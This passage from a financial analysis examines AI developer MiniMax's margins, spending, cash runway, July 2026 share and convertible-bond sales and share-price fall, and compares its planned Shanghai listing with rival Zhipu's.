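Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of providing a service, which for a model developer is largely computing. MiniMax's gross profit was US$20.1 million in all of 2025 and US$20.8 million in the first half of 2026, although revenue in those six months was 47% higher than in all of 2025.

MiniMax presented the half-year as an improvement because its margin had been only 12.1% a year earlier. It credited more efficient infrastructure and said costs had risen mainly in line with revenue. The comparison is accurate but omits the second half of 2025, when the margin was 33.7%. Between that half and the next, revenue grew by US$68.0 million and the cost of providing services grew by US$63.5 million, leaving MiniMax less than seven cents of each additional dollar of revenue after those costs.

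The company did not explain the decline. Lower prices are the most likely cause, since MiniMax's token use grew much faster than its revenue in 2026. Free or heavily discounted use would have the same effect.

The overall margin fell even though the Open Platform's share of revenue rose sharply. Some analysts had expected the move towards developers to make MiniMax more profitable. CMB International's *Evolving into a one-stop AI platform* (2026), a research report from a Chinese investment bank, forecast rising margins partly because the bank considered the Open Platform a higher-margin business than the apps. The bank also expected M3's higher prices to support margins, but MiniMax soon cut those prices.

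CMB International forecast a gross profit of US$102 million for 2026, which would require about US$81 million in the second half. MiniMax could still reach that if sales are much higher than the bank expected. If August's pace continued, revenue for the year would be nearly US$500 million, and a second-half gross margin of about 21% would be enough.

MiniMax is far from breaking even. It spent US$354 million on research, sales and administration in the first half. To cover spending at that rate, it would need almost US$4 billion of revenue a year at a gross margin of 17.9%, or about five times its ARR in August. At the 33.7% margin of late 2025, it would need about US$2.1 billion.

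### What the money buys

MiniMax's operating expenses, including the cost of serving customers, were about US$450 million in the first half of 2026. Research accounted for 66%, serving customers for 21%, and sales and administration for 13%.

Research spending in those six months exceeded the total for 2025. MiniMax attributed the rise mainly to cloud services for training, as it updated its models more often. Research spending grew by 139% from a year earlier while revenue grew by 283%, which the company called a sign of efficiency. In dollars, however, research spending rose by US$173 million, twice the increase in revenue.

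MiniMax spent US$68.9 million on staff across all departments, including share-based pay, so at least US$228 million of its research budget went on other things, chiefly computing. Its selling costs fell 18% to US$27.0 million, partly because it spent less on promotion.

Most of MiniMax's computing suppliers and their prices are not public. Alibaba is an exception because it owns about 11% of the company, and Hong Kong's rules require disclosure of large dealings with major shareholders. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) gives its purchases from Alibaba Cloud and the new limits it proposed in August:

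| Year | Purchases from Alibaba Cloud | Original limit | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US$3.1 million | | |
| 2024 | US$10.0 million | | |
| 2025 | US$75.9 million | | |
| 2026 | US$75.6 million in the first half | US$115 million | US$300 million |
| 2027 | | US$125 million | US$400 million |
| 2028 | | US$135 million | US$500 million |

MiniMax has not promised to spend up to these limits, but the 2026 limit would let it spend US$224 million with Alibaba Cloud in the second half, three times as much as in the first. Its purchases from Alibaba Cloud equaled 30% of research spending in 2025 and about 25% in the first half of 2026, so it must also rent a great deal from other companies. MiniMax says its five largest suppliers accounted for 57.5% of its purchases in 2025.

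As both a shareholder and a supplier, Alibaba could overcharge MiniMax. Gram Capital, the independent adviser MiniMax hired to assess the new limits, compared three purchases from Alibaba Cloud with six similar ones from other suppliers and found Alibaba's prices no worse. This gives some reassurance, though the sample is small. Alibaba bought only about US$0.5 million of MiniMax's services in the first half, so its spending did not drive MiniMax's growth.

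MiniMax has also begun to buy equipment. Its property and equipment grew from US$1.6 million at the end of 2025 to US$74.9 million six months later, while a category of long-term assets that includes advance payments grew from US$0.9 million to US$100.8 million. MiniMax did not say what it had bought, but computing hardware is a plausible guess. In August, Yan told investors that a large cluster of domestic chips would soon go online, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026).

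### Computing abroad and the American chip rule

Neither the interim results nor the August circular separates computing rented in China from computing rented abroad. The Alibaba figures don't show the split either, because Alibaba Cloud runs data centres in several countries. MiniMax earns about 60% of its revenue outside the mainland and probably serves some of those customers from foreign data centres, but the amount is unknown.

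Renting computing power abroad had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

MiniMax does not appear to have commented on the rule, and its latest accounts are from August. It has still been preparing for a shortage of foreign chips by making M3, H3 and M4 work on Chinese processors. This should do more to protect its ability to serve customers than its ability to train new models, because training needs many powerful chips working together for long periods. If MiniMax had to replace foreign computing capacity with capacity in China, it would probably need more money, much of it in yuan.

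### How long the cash would last

MiniMax held US$1.05 billion at the end of 2025. Nearly half was in wealth management products and structured deposits, including about US$70 million in long-term products.

The interim results do not include a cash flow statement. *MiniMax Group Inc. MNMXF*, a page from the American financial data provider Weiss Ratings, lists US$159.05 million of cash used in operations and US$93.81 million of capital spending for each of the first two quarters of 2026. Two quarters are very unlikely to have identical figures, so Weiss Ratings almost certainly divided half-year totals by two. Those totals would be US$318 million for operations and US$188 million for capital spending, or US$506 million together.

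MiniMax's own figures support that sum. The company received about US$675 million from its IPO after expenses and borrowed US$98 million from banks, but its cash and investments grew by only US$272 million. It must have used the difference, about US$501 million.

At this pace, the money MiniMax had at the end of 2025 would last:

- almost 20 months, until late August 2027, if it paid only for operations (US$53 million a month)
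- about 12 and a half months, until mid-January 2027, if it also kept buying equipment (US$84 million a month).

Both estimates assume that spending stays constant and that MiniMax raises no new money, can sell its investments at their stated value, and gets the same credit from banks and suppliers as before. They also leave out any damages from lawsuits. MiniMax has set aside nothing for its intellectual property cases, saying it can't predict the outcome. The longer estimate suits a company that rents its computing, and the shorter one is closer to what MiniMax did in the first half of 2026.

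MiniMax has since raised enough money to avoid a crisis in January. With the proceeds of its July fundraising, it would have had about US$3.35 billion. But it also plans to spend much faster, and expects the July money to pay for an additional US$92.6 million a month of research and infrastructure until the end of 2027. If that comes on top of the earlier US$84 million a month, the US$3.35 billion would last until about January 2028.

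Part of the money raised in July came from a convertible bond, a loan that the lender may exchange for shares instead of being repaid. If MiniMax had to repay the bond's full HK$6.5 billion (US$829 million) when it falls due in 2027, its cash would run out around September of that year. Higher gross profit would make the cash last longer in either case.

MiniMax's record suggests that it may spend even faster than planned. It expected the money from its Hong Kong IPO to last until as late as the end of 2030, but by 21 August 2026 it had spent about three-quarters of it, including all of the HK$2.65 billion allocated to computing infrastructure for model research.

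### MiniMax's reasons for raising more

MiniMax has barely explained why it wants a mainland listing. In its May announcement, it said only that it had kept assessing the capital markets since its Hong Kong IPO, including the possibility of a STAR Market listing. Its plan for the proceeds is not public.

The company explained its need for capital more fully in August, when it asked shareholders for authority to issue new shares in Hong Kong equal to 20% of the existing total. It said its models and products required "substantial and ongoing capital investment", particularly in infrastructure and research, and it also wanted money for foreign expansion and general purposes. It preferred shares to loans because loans carry interest and can take a long time to negotiate. It had no concrete plan to use the authority.

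MiniMax needs capital, but this is as much a reason to raise money in Hong Kong as in Shanghai. Its argument about speed favours Hong Kong. The company announced its July share sale on the 10th and completed it on the 14th, whereas it has already spent six months in tutoring for a mainland listing. A Shanghai listing would, however, raise yuan, which MiniMax could spend on Chinese chips, domestic cloud services and staff in Shanghai, and use to repay its bank loans, which are mostly in yuan.

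### Do the losses make a listing premature?

DoNews was sceptical of the plan, describing MiniMax as still mired in losses. It cited losses of nearly US$2.7 billion over four years and an operating cash outflow of US$280 million in 2025. The loss total makes the business look worse than it is, because adjusted losses for the same years were about US$596 million and most of the rest came from the revaluation of preferred shares. The cash outflow is stronger evidence for DoNews's view, especially since MiniMax used more cash in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

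CMB International recommended buying the shares in June while forecasting adjusted losses of US$423 million in 2026, US$479 million in 2027 and US$324 million in 2028. MiniMax's adjusted loss in the first half of 2026 was 69% of the full-year forecast.

The bank still expected operations to bring in US$331 million of cash in 2028, but that forecast depends on suppliers waiting much longer to be paid. MiniMax would owe them US$1.02 billion at the end of that year, almost as much as its full-year cost of providing services. Its bills normally fall due within 30 to 90 days, so it will probably need outside funding for longer than the forecast implies.

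MiniMax's falling gross margin is a stronger argument against listing now than its losses, because the company has not yet shown that selling more of its services will eventually pay for its research. The losses alone are a weak argument because a company with large research costs has good reason to raise money before it runs short, and MiniMax may not make a profit until after 2028.

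## The fall in the share price and the money raised in Hong Kong

MiniMax's shares fell from eight times their issue price in March 2026 to about three-fifths of that price in late November. Between those dates, the company raised HK$16.04 billion (about US$2 billion) in Hong Kong, almost three times the proceeds of its IPO.

The IPO raised HK$5.54 billion before expenses, more than the HK$4.82 billion reported in January. The increase came from another 4,379,640 shares, the same number the over-allotment option covered. MiniMax disclosed that it had issued them in its August circular to shareholders.

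The share price affects the Shanghai plan because MiniMax has to stay above the minimum market value for a red-chip company. A lower price also means selling more of the company to raise the same amount.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Multiple of issue price | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | HK$165 | 1.0 | Issue price in the IPO |
| March | HK$1,330 | 8.1 | Peak |
| 29 May | HK$840 | 5.1 | Tutoring agreement signed |
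| 22 June | HK$615.50 | 3.7 | Rally after the STAR Market rule change |
| 8 July | HK$362.60 | 2.2 | Last day of the main lock-up |
| 9 July | HK$297.40 | 1.8 | Lock-up ends |
| 10 July | HK$268.60 | 1.6 | Share and bond sale announced |
| 27 August | HK$314 | 1.9 | Day after the half-year results |
| 22 October | Below HK$165 | Under 1.0 | Hong Kong technology shares fall |
| 23 November, morning | HK$97.40 | 0.6 | Record low earlier that morning |
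| 4 December | About HK$155.40 | 0.9 | Day after the release of M4 |
| 7 December, midday | HK$175.20 | 1.1 | Third day of large gains |

The peak share price comes from *00100 MINIMAX-W 個股報價*, a quote page run by the Hong Kong financial broadcaster now財經. *解禁时刻开启，但MiniMax还没到“验牌”时刻* (2026), a commentary on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), gives HK$1,238 instead, which may be the highest closing price. The latest close, about HK$155.40 on 4 December, is calculated from *MINIMAX-W涨超8%* (2026), in which Yicai (第一财经) reported the shares up 8.75% at HK$169 early on 7 December.

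### How the lock-up held the price up

Before 9 July, investors could trade less than a tenth of MiniMax's shares, at most about 31 million. If buyers wanted 5 million more shares than holders were willing to sell at the current price, the price would have to rise until holders agreed to sell those 5 million, or 16% of the tradable shares. If 138 million shares were tradable, 5 million would be less than 4% of them, and the price would not need to rise nearly as far.

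Market value is the latest share price multiplied by all of a company's shares, including those that nobody can sell. MiniMax's market value was roughly HK$417 billion at the March peak, but trading in a small fraction of its shares had set the price, and the large shareholders could not have sold theirs at that price.

The investment bank CICC estimated that the end of the lock-up released about 146 million shares, or 63% of the Class A shares. Another estimate put the number at about 107 million, or 34% of the whole company. Even on the lower estimate, the number of tradable shares more than quadrupled overnight.

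On the morning of 9 July the shares opened at HK$359, slightly below the previous close, and climbed to HK$397. They then fell to more than 20% below the previous close before ending the day at HK$297.40, down 18%. Investors traded HK$6.84 billion of shares, according to The Standard's *MiniMax plans to issue HK$6.5 billion of guaranteed convertible bonds, Bloomberg reports*. At that day's prices, that equals between 17 million and 24 million shares.

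Even if all of those shares had just come out of lock-up, they would have been less than a quarter of the lower estimate, so most of the newly freed shareholders did not sell that day. The price still fell because buyers had to allow for what those shareholders might sell later.

Investors had also known for months that the lock-up would end on 9 July. Anyone who expected heavy selling that day had good reason to sell earlier, so the approaching expiry probably caused some of the 41% fall in the shares between 22 June and 8 July too.

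Several large holders, including state-backed funds and the founders, had said publicly that they would keep their shares. TMTPost pointed out that such promises are not legally binding and that many of the holders are financial investors, who have to sell eventually. When the lock-up on shares in the chip designer Cambricon ended, two shareholders announced plans to sell within days. About another 12% of MiniMax's shares were due for release between late August and early October, and the founders' voluntary 12-month lock-up ends in January 2027.

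A Shanghai listing could help these investors only indirectly, by raising the Hong Kong share price. TMTPost also suggested that it could give them another way to sell their shares, but this is mostly wrong for a red-chip company, because existing shareholders can't sell in the mainland offering or move their Hong Kong shares to Shanghai.

### Other explanations for the fall

The lock-up can't explain the whole fall in the share price, because the shares recovered to HK$314 by late August, after the first two days of selling, and then lost 69% by 23 November.

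MiniMax's shares became less scarce in July mainly because more of them could be traded. In early 2026, investors had very few developers of large models to choose from, and TMTPost argued that listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot could make shares in such companies less special. Those listings don't explain the fall well, because MiniMax had lost 73% of its peak value by 8 July, before any of the three had listed. New listings also don't always hurt older ones. On 1 December, Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 11% after Anthropic's had jumped 16% overnight, according to headlines on now財經.

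Investors have reacted strongly to MiniMax's models. On 22 June the shares rose 23.89% while the Hang Seng Index fell. CNFOL (中金在线), in *MiniMax单日大涨近24%，科创板扩围+开源M3双轮驱动* (2026), credited both the extension of the STAR Market's fifth listing standard to AI and the release of M3's weights. The effects of the two are hard to separate, but the rally is further evidence that the Shanghai plan did not cause the fall in the shares on 1 June.

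MiniMax then released no new text model until the low-priced M3.1 Flash on 19 October, the day DeepSeek launched a competing model. Three days later, MiniMax's shares were below their issue price. Disappointment with its products, or a preference for its rivals', plausibly explains part of the fall in the share price that autumn.

The response to M4 partly supports this view. The shares rose more than 19% on 3 December on rumours of the model. The next day they were up nearly 48% at one stage and closed up more than 17%, although the Hang Seng Index fell 1.17%, as Eastmoney reported in *港股收盘丨恒指跌1.17% MINIMAX-W收涨超17%* (2026). National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) reported in *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026) that M4 ranked first among open models on several software engineering and web development tests. M4 costs 5 yuan per million input tokens and 20 yuan per million output tokens, five times as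 much as M3.1 Flash, so each customer who upgrades could bring in much more revenue.

Caixin (财新网) reported in *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026) that investors had been worried that Chinese developers were running short of computing power. M4 only partly eased that concern. MiniMax has adapted the model to run on Chinese chips but did not train it on them, National Business Daily noted.

李澤銘, investment director at Blue Water Capital, saw no clear improvement in the business itself. He told now財經 that the price had sunk so low that a little good news was enough to make short sellers, who bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares, buy shares to close their positions. MiniMax also joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December, as 伊万 (2026) noted in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*, which obliged funds that track the index to buy. The rally is therefore weaker evidence about M4 than its size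 suggests.

The wider fall in AI shares explains little of MiniMax's decline before July, because Zhipu's shares reached a record on 22 June, when MiniMax's were at less than half their peak. It explains much more of the autumn decline. MiniMax fell by as much as 7.33% on the morning of 22 October, when the Hang Seng Tech Index was down 3.65%, according to JRJ (金融界) in *MiniMax跌破发行价，跌幅一度达7.33%* (2026). On 16 November, MiniMax dropped more than 13% and Zhipu more than 10%, Eastmoney reported in *港股大模型概念股走低 MINIMAX跌超13%* (2026). MiniMax's record low a week later followed falls of 8.48% in Oracle and 5.93% in Meta on Wall Street, Eastmoney noted.

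MiniMax's own problems probably caused most of the fall in its share price up to July: too few tradable shares in the spring, the dispute over M3's billing and then the end of the lock-up. In the autumn, investors turned against AI shares in general, and MiniMax fell further than most, probably because it had little new to offer and more of its shares were coming out of lock-up. Daily prices can't show how much each cause contributed.

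### The share sale of July

Before trading began on 10 July, the day after the lock-up ended, MiniMax signed the agreement to sell new shares, according to Zhitong Financial's *MINIMAX-W (00100) proposes to place 35.6 million new Class A shares* (2026). Hong Kong generally bars newly listed companies from issuing more shares in their first six months, so this was about the earliest date possible. The shares fell another 9.8% that day, to HK$268.60, according to Liu's *MiniMax Sinks for Second Day* (2026).

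MiniMax raised the money by placing 35.6 million Class A shares at HK$268 each, 9.9% below the previous close, and issuing a HK$6.5 billion convertible bond. Morgan Stanley and UBS arranged both. MiniMax completed the placing on 14 July and the bond issue on 16 July, according to its *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate*.

| | Placing | Convertible bond | Total |
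|---|---|---|---|
| Before expenses | HK$9.54 billion | HK$6.50 billion | HK$16.04 billion |
| After expenses | HK$9.44 billion | HK$6.43 billion | HK$15.88 billion |
| New shares | 35,600,000 | 19,402,985 if all holders convert | 55,002,985 |

The six-month wait was expensive. At the 29 May price, MiniMax could have raised the same HK$9.54 billion by selling about 11.4 million shares, less than a third of the number it sold. Analysts had not warned investors of such a low price. In the first week of July, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Citi all recommended buying the shares, with target prices of HK$860, HK$500 and HK$533.

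At least six investors independent of the company bought the placed shares, which made up 10.19% of the enlarged company. A 1% stake in MiniMax before the sale became about 0.90% afterwards, and would fall to 0.85% if every bondholder converted. Yan's stake fell from 25.22% to 22.65%, and would fall to 21.46% on full conversion. MiniMax diluted its shareholders slightly more in September by issuing 3,244,875 shares under a staff share plan, according to its monthly return.

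MiniMax allocated the money as follows:

- 80% (HK$12.7 billion) to AI infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027
- 10% (HK$1.59 billion) to selling its products abroad and developing its agent software, which it calls Harness, by July 2028
- 10% (HK$1.59 billion) to working capital and general purposes by June 2029.

The infrastructure includes new-generation AI accelerators (specialised chips that train and run models) and high-bandwidth networks to connect them, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026). By 21 August MiniMax had spent about HK$1.01 billion of the total, including HK$732 million on infrastructure and research, leaving HK$14.86 billion unspent. It spent roughly HK$590 million a month, a little below the HK$726 million its plan implies.

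### How the convertible bond works

Because bondholders can choose between shares at a fixed price and repayment in cash, MiniMax could borrow more cheaply than with an ordinary bond.

MiniMax set the conversion price at HK$335 a share, 25% above the placing price. At that price, holders could exchange the full HK$6.5 billion of bonds for the 19,402,985 shares shown in the table.

The Standard, citing a Bloomberg report on the sales documents, wrote that at maturity MiniMax would repay 102.75% of the amount borrowed. It also reported a coupon, or regular interest payment, of 2.75% a year. That is incorrect, because MiniMax calls the bond "zero coupon" in its own filings. The newspaper probably mistook the bond's yield for a coupon, since a lender who pays 100 and gets back 102.75 a year later earns 2.75%.

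| Share price | Value of 2,985 shares | Cash repayment | Better choice for the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$97.40 (23 November) | HK$291,000 | HK$1,027,500 | Cash |
| HK$175.20 (7 December) | HK$523,000 | HK$1,027,500 | Cash |
| HK$335 | HK$1,000,000 | HK$1,027,500 | Cash, by a little |
| HK$400 | HK$1,194,000 | HK$1,027,500 | Shares |

Holders of the convertible debt would start to prefer shares to cash repayment at a share price of about HK$344, nearly twice the price on 7 December. According to MiniMax's October return, the full HK$6.5 billion was still outstanding at the end of the month, with none converted. Unless the shares recover strongly, the company will owe about HK$6.68 billion (US$852 million) in cash.

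The completion notice gives only the year of maturity, 2027. If 2.75% is both the annual yield and the total premium at repayment, the bond lasts about one year and would mature around mid-July 2027. The notice describes no right for holders to demand early repayment. The full terms of such bonds often include this right for events such as a delisting or a change of control, but a scheduled early repayment date is less necessary for a bond this short.

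The borrower is MiniMax Innovations Limited, a subsidiary also registered in the Cayman Islands, according to Maples Group, whose law firm advised MiniMax on the deal. MiniMax Group Inc., the listed parent, guarantees the debt unconditionally and irrevocably, so if the subsidiary failed to pay, bondholders could claim against the company that wants to sell shares in Shanghai. CITIC would have to cover the bond in its investigation. MiniMax promised to report both parts of the fundraising to the CSRC.

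### The shareholder meeting of 15 September

In June, shareholders had given MiniMax's directors a general mandate, or standing permission to issue new shares up to 20% of the existing total without a separate vote. The July fundraising used 87.69% of it, which left room for only 7.7 million shares until the next annual meeting, in mid-June 2027. In its circular of 26 August, MiniMax called an online meeting for 15 September and asked shareholders to approve:

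- higher limits on its dealings with Alibaba
- a fresh mandate to issue up to 20% of its shares, or about 69.8 million
- an extension of that mandate to cover any shares the company bought back.

The Alibaba limits cover sales as well as purchases. MiniMax proposed to raise the limit on its sales to Alibaba from US$0.65 million to US$7.5 million for 2026, and to US$33 million by 2028. It expected a much larger model to bring in more business, because sales to business customers had risen by 80% to 90% in the two months after a new release in 2025.

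MiniMax needed independent advice because its most powerful shareholders had an interest in the outcome. Alibaba, which owns 11.36% of the company, would be the other party to the contracts, so it could not vote on them. A new mandate between annual meetings needs the approval of independent shareholders, and Yan, as controlling shareholder, could not vote in favour. MiniMax's three independent directors formed a committee to advise the remaining shareholders, and Gram Capital advised the committee. Both recommended voting for the proposals.

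Under these rules, independent investors could have blocked the mandate, which they could not do in an ordinary vote. Excluding Yan's shares and the unvested staff shares left about 312 million votes. Co-founder Yun Yeyi held about 22% of them through Class B shares with ten votes each, and Alibaba held about 13%.

Gram Capital argued for the mandate because MiniMax was using up its IPO money quickly and might need to act fast. But the company still had nearly HK$15 billion from July and no plan to use the new authority. Issuing all the shares the mandate allowed would reduce the public's share of the company from 62.44% to 52.04%. Shareholders usually approve such requests, especially when an independent adviser supports them, but MiniMax's monthly returns for September and October don't confirm the result or show any shares sold under a new mandate.

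### Is Shanghai now more urgent or less?

The money raised in July made the listing much less urgent in 2026. MiniMax has enough cash to operate into the second half of 2027 even if it repays the bond in full, so a few more months of tutoring would do little harm. The company also showed it could raise HK$16 billion in Hong Kong within a week of announcing the sale.

The bond makes it harder for MiniMax to fund itself in 2027. Unlike the HK$9.44 billion from the placing, the bond has to be repaid, probably more than five months before the end of that year. MiniMax also plans to spend HK$12.7 billion on infrastructure and research by the end of 2027. The company can cover both from its total cash, but it would need new funding soon afterwards.

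MiniMax could look for that funding in Hong Kong, but to raise HK$6.68 billion at HK$175.20 a share, it would have to sell about 38 million new shares, more than it placed in July to raise HK$9.54 billion. At the 23 November price of HK$97.40, even using all of a new 20% mandate would have raised only about HK$6.8 billion, barely enough to repay the bond.

Selling a tenth of the enlarged company in Shanghai at the 7 December price would raise a similar sum, about HK$6.9 billion, and more if mainland investors paid a premium. MiniMax could make only limited direct use of the yuan to repay a Hong Kong dollar bond, but it could spend them on its costs in China and keep more of its foreign currency for the bondholders.

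The bond therefore gives MiniMax a reason to finish the Shanghai listing by the middle of 2027, although it can repay the bond without the listing. A recovery in the shares would weaken that reason. If the price rose above HK$344, holders would convert their bonds into shares and MiniMax would no longer owe the debt. It could also raise more money in Hong Kong on far better terms than it got in July.

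## Zhipu's attempt at the same double listing

Zhipu, MiniMax's Beijing-based rival, is closer to a Shanghai listing. It had finished tutoring by early July 2026, and its shareholders have approved an offering, but by early December it had not announced an application.

A Tsinghua University team led by computer science professor Tang Jie founded Zhipu in June 2019. The company turned to large language models in 2020 and became known for helping to develop GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model with more than 100 billion parameters, according to TechNode (2025). It still uses the GLM name for its models. The listed company's English name was Knowledge Atlas Technology until 2026, when it changed to Z.AI Co., Ltd.

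Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax. It sold shares at HK$116.20 each and raised about HK$4.35 billion. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that advised Zhipu on the sale, called the IPO the world's first by a developer of large AI models.

### Fourteen months from tutoring to inspection

Zhipu began preparing for a mainland listing in April 2025, before its Hong Kong IPO, with the investment bank CICC as its tutor. It was the first of China's six best-known AI start-ups to do so. It added a second tutor, the brokerage Guotai Haitong, in February 2026. CICC later ended its role, leaving Guotai Haitong as the only tutor at the inspection, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026).

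| Step | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring begins | April 2025 | 29 May 2026 |
| Hong Kong listing | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Directors approve an offering | 1 June 2026 | Not announced |
| Acceptance inspection begins | 17 June 2026 | Not announced |
| Shareholders approve the offering | 22 June 2026 | Not announced |
| Tutoring complete | By 7 July 2026 | Not announced |
| Application to the Shanghai exchange | Not announced | Not announced |

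If MiniMax moved at Zhipu's pace, it would reach the inspection in late July 2027. It should be able to move faster, because Zhipu was preparing its Hong Kong IPO for much of that time and MiniMax had already completed its own. The inspection can be quick, as Zhipu passed in under three weeks.

On 7 July Zhipu denied press reports that it had withdrawn from pre-listing tutoring. In its *Clarification Announcement*, it said the articles were inaccurate and did not "reflect the actual sequence of events", and that it suspected malicious speculation. 魏 (2026), in *撤回A股上市辅导备案？*, reported that Zhipu pointed to the CSRC's website, which showed the tutoring as complete.

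Zhipu had an interest in denying the reports, since it launched a large share sale two days later. But anyone could check the denial against the CSRC's website, and in October Eastmoney also described the tutoring as complete. CICC's departure may have caused the confusion, because a firm that stops tutoring a company has to withdraw its registration, and a reporter could easily have mistaken that for the end of the listing plan.

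### Why Zhipu has not applied

Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), the monthly share return that Zhipu filed on 4 December, lists shares traded in Hong Kong and unlisted shares but no A shares. Zhipu has promised to announce any major progress on the Shanghai offering but has not announced that the exchange has accepted an application. Zhipu has passed the inspection, so an application could be in confidential pre-review. Otherwise, it has probably not applied.

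Zhipu has not explained the delay. The most likely reason in the summer was that it could raise money faster elsewhere. It raised HK$31.4 billion in Hong Kong in July and about US$5 billion in September, each time within days of announcing the sale. A Shanghai application would have taken months to bring in any money.

Zhipu's share price has since fallen, which gives the company another reason to wait. Its shares reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, the day shareholders approved the Shanghai plan. According to National Business Daily's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强* (2026), they traded at HK$350.40 on 27 November, 88% below the peak. A company that expects its shares to recover has good reason to postpone selling more of them. But the low price can't explain why Zhipu did not apply in early July, when its shares still traded above HK$1,800.

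Under the original tutoring rules, Zhipu's completion letter expires after 12 months, so the company must apply by early July 2027 or repeat the tutoring and inspection.

### What Zhipu wants to raise in Shanghai

Zhipu's directors approved an offering of up to 15 billion yuan on 1 June. Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) gives the intended uses:

- 12 billion yuan for general-purpose base models
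- 2 billion yuan for the platform through which customers pay to use its models
- 1 billion yuan for working capital.

In *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*, Lee described the 15 billion yuan total as more than double what Zhipu had raised in its Hong Kong IPO. The total was worth roughly HK$17.3 billion, about four times the IPO proceeds.

Zhipu planned to sell between 9.1 million and 38.8 million A shares, or 2% to 8% of the enlarged company, according to RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. To raise the full 15 billion yuan, it would have needed a price of about HK$1,900 a share if it sold the smallest number, or about HK$450 if it sold the largest. The higher price is close to the record of HK$1,993 that its Hong Kong shares set on 29 May.

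Zhipu's shares have fallen below both of those prices. At HK$350.40, selling all 38.8 million shares would bring in about 11.6 billion yuan. Zhipu would need mainland investors to pay 29% more than Hong Kong investors, just under the 30% to 40% premium that Lei Diwang's article suggested. Otherwise it would have to accept less money or ask shareholders to approve a larger sale.

Zhipu's Hong Kong shares fell 7% to HK$1,363 on 2 June, the day after it announced the plan. Stockopedia's *Zhipu AI Hong Kong shares fall on Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing plan*, which carries a Reuters market note, attributed the fall to concern about dilution. Unlike MiniMax, Zhipu had published the number of shares it might sell, so investors could calculate the dilution. But the shares were already heading for a third day of losses. New shares sold at a fair price also bring in cash, so an 8% increase in the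 share count does not by itself justify a 7% fall.

### The Hong Kong sales of July and September

On 9 July, Zhipu offered 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous close, to raise HK$31.4 billion for hardware and research. That is about 27 billion yuan, or 1.8 times the most it plans to raise in Shanghai. Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 9% that morning. MiniMax's shares fell sharply the same day.

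Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion that week by selling 4.25% of the enlarged company. MiniMax sold a larger stake, 10.19%, a day later but raised only HK$9.54 billion. Zhipu's share count has since risen by exactly the number of shares in its July and September placings, so it sold all the shares it offered.

In September Zhipu combined a placing with a convertible bond, as MiniMax had done in July. It sold 21,965,000 shares at HK$714, less than half the July price, for HK$15.7 billion. It also borrowed 20.14 billion yuan through the bond, payable in US dollars, according to Yicai's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). 吕 (2026) reported in *智谱以零息+溢价转股形式融资50亿美元* that the proceeds of both are mainly for the next GLM models and the computing they need.

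Zhipu's bond is cheaper for the borrower than MiniMax's. Neither bond pays regular interest, but MiniMax has to repay 102.75% of what it borrowed. Zhipu's lenders paid 100.5% of the bond's face value and will get back 100%, accepting a small loss in exchange for the right to convert the debt into shares at HK$892.50 each.

That right is worth little unless the shares rise to about two and a half times their late November price. If they don't, Zhipu will have to repay 20.14 billion yuan in 2027, a third more than it hopes to raise in Shanghai. It should have enough money, having raised about HK$71 billion (roughly 61 billion yuan) in Hong Kong since its IPO, four times its Shanghai target. Zhipu therefore doesn't need the Shanghai listing to fund itself in the short run.

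Zhipu may still want the listing for other reasons. When DoNews reported the plan in February, it mentioned higher valuations and a broader base of investors on the mainland. The listing would also benefit some existing shareholders. About 46% of Zhipu's shares, worth some HK$79 billion in late November, are unlisted. After a mainland listing, such shares ordinarily become A shares, which their owners can sell once any lock-up ends. MiniMax's existing shareholders would not get this benefit.

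### Zhipu and MiniMax compared

The table converts MiniMax's accounts at 6.77 yuan to the dollar.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Mainland China | Cayman Islands |
| Share classes | Ordinary shares, some traded in Hong Kong and some unlisted | Class A with one vote, Class B with ten |
| Revenue, 2025 | 724 million yuan | About 535 million yuan |
| Reported loss, 2025 | 4.7 billion yuan | About 12.7 billion yuan |
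| Revenue, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | About 789 million yuan |
| Reported loss, first half of 2026 | 2.1 billion yuan | About 2.4 billion yuan |
| Main customers | Businesses and developers | Businesses and developers, with over a third of revenue from consumers |
| ARR, August 2026 | US$1.6 billion, platform only | Over US$800 million, whole company |
| Peak market value | Over HK$1.3 trillion (June) | About HK$417 billion (March) |
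| Market value, 27 November 2026 | HK$171 billion | HK$39 billion |
| Raised in Hong Kong since the IPO | About HK$71 billion | HK$16 billion |
| Stage reached | Tutoring complete | Tutoring |

The half-year losses are the better comparison, because most of MiniMax's 2025 loss came from revaluing preferred shares. Zhipu lost about 2.2 yuan for each yuan of revenue in the half-year and MiniMax lost about 3.1, so the companies are fairly similar on that measure. The Zhipu figure uses its loss to shareholders from Eastmoney's *智谱(02513)盘中跌超10%* (2026).

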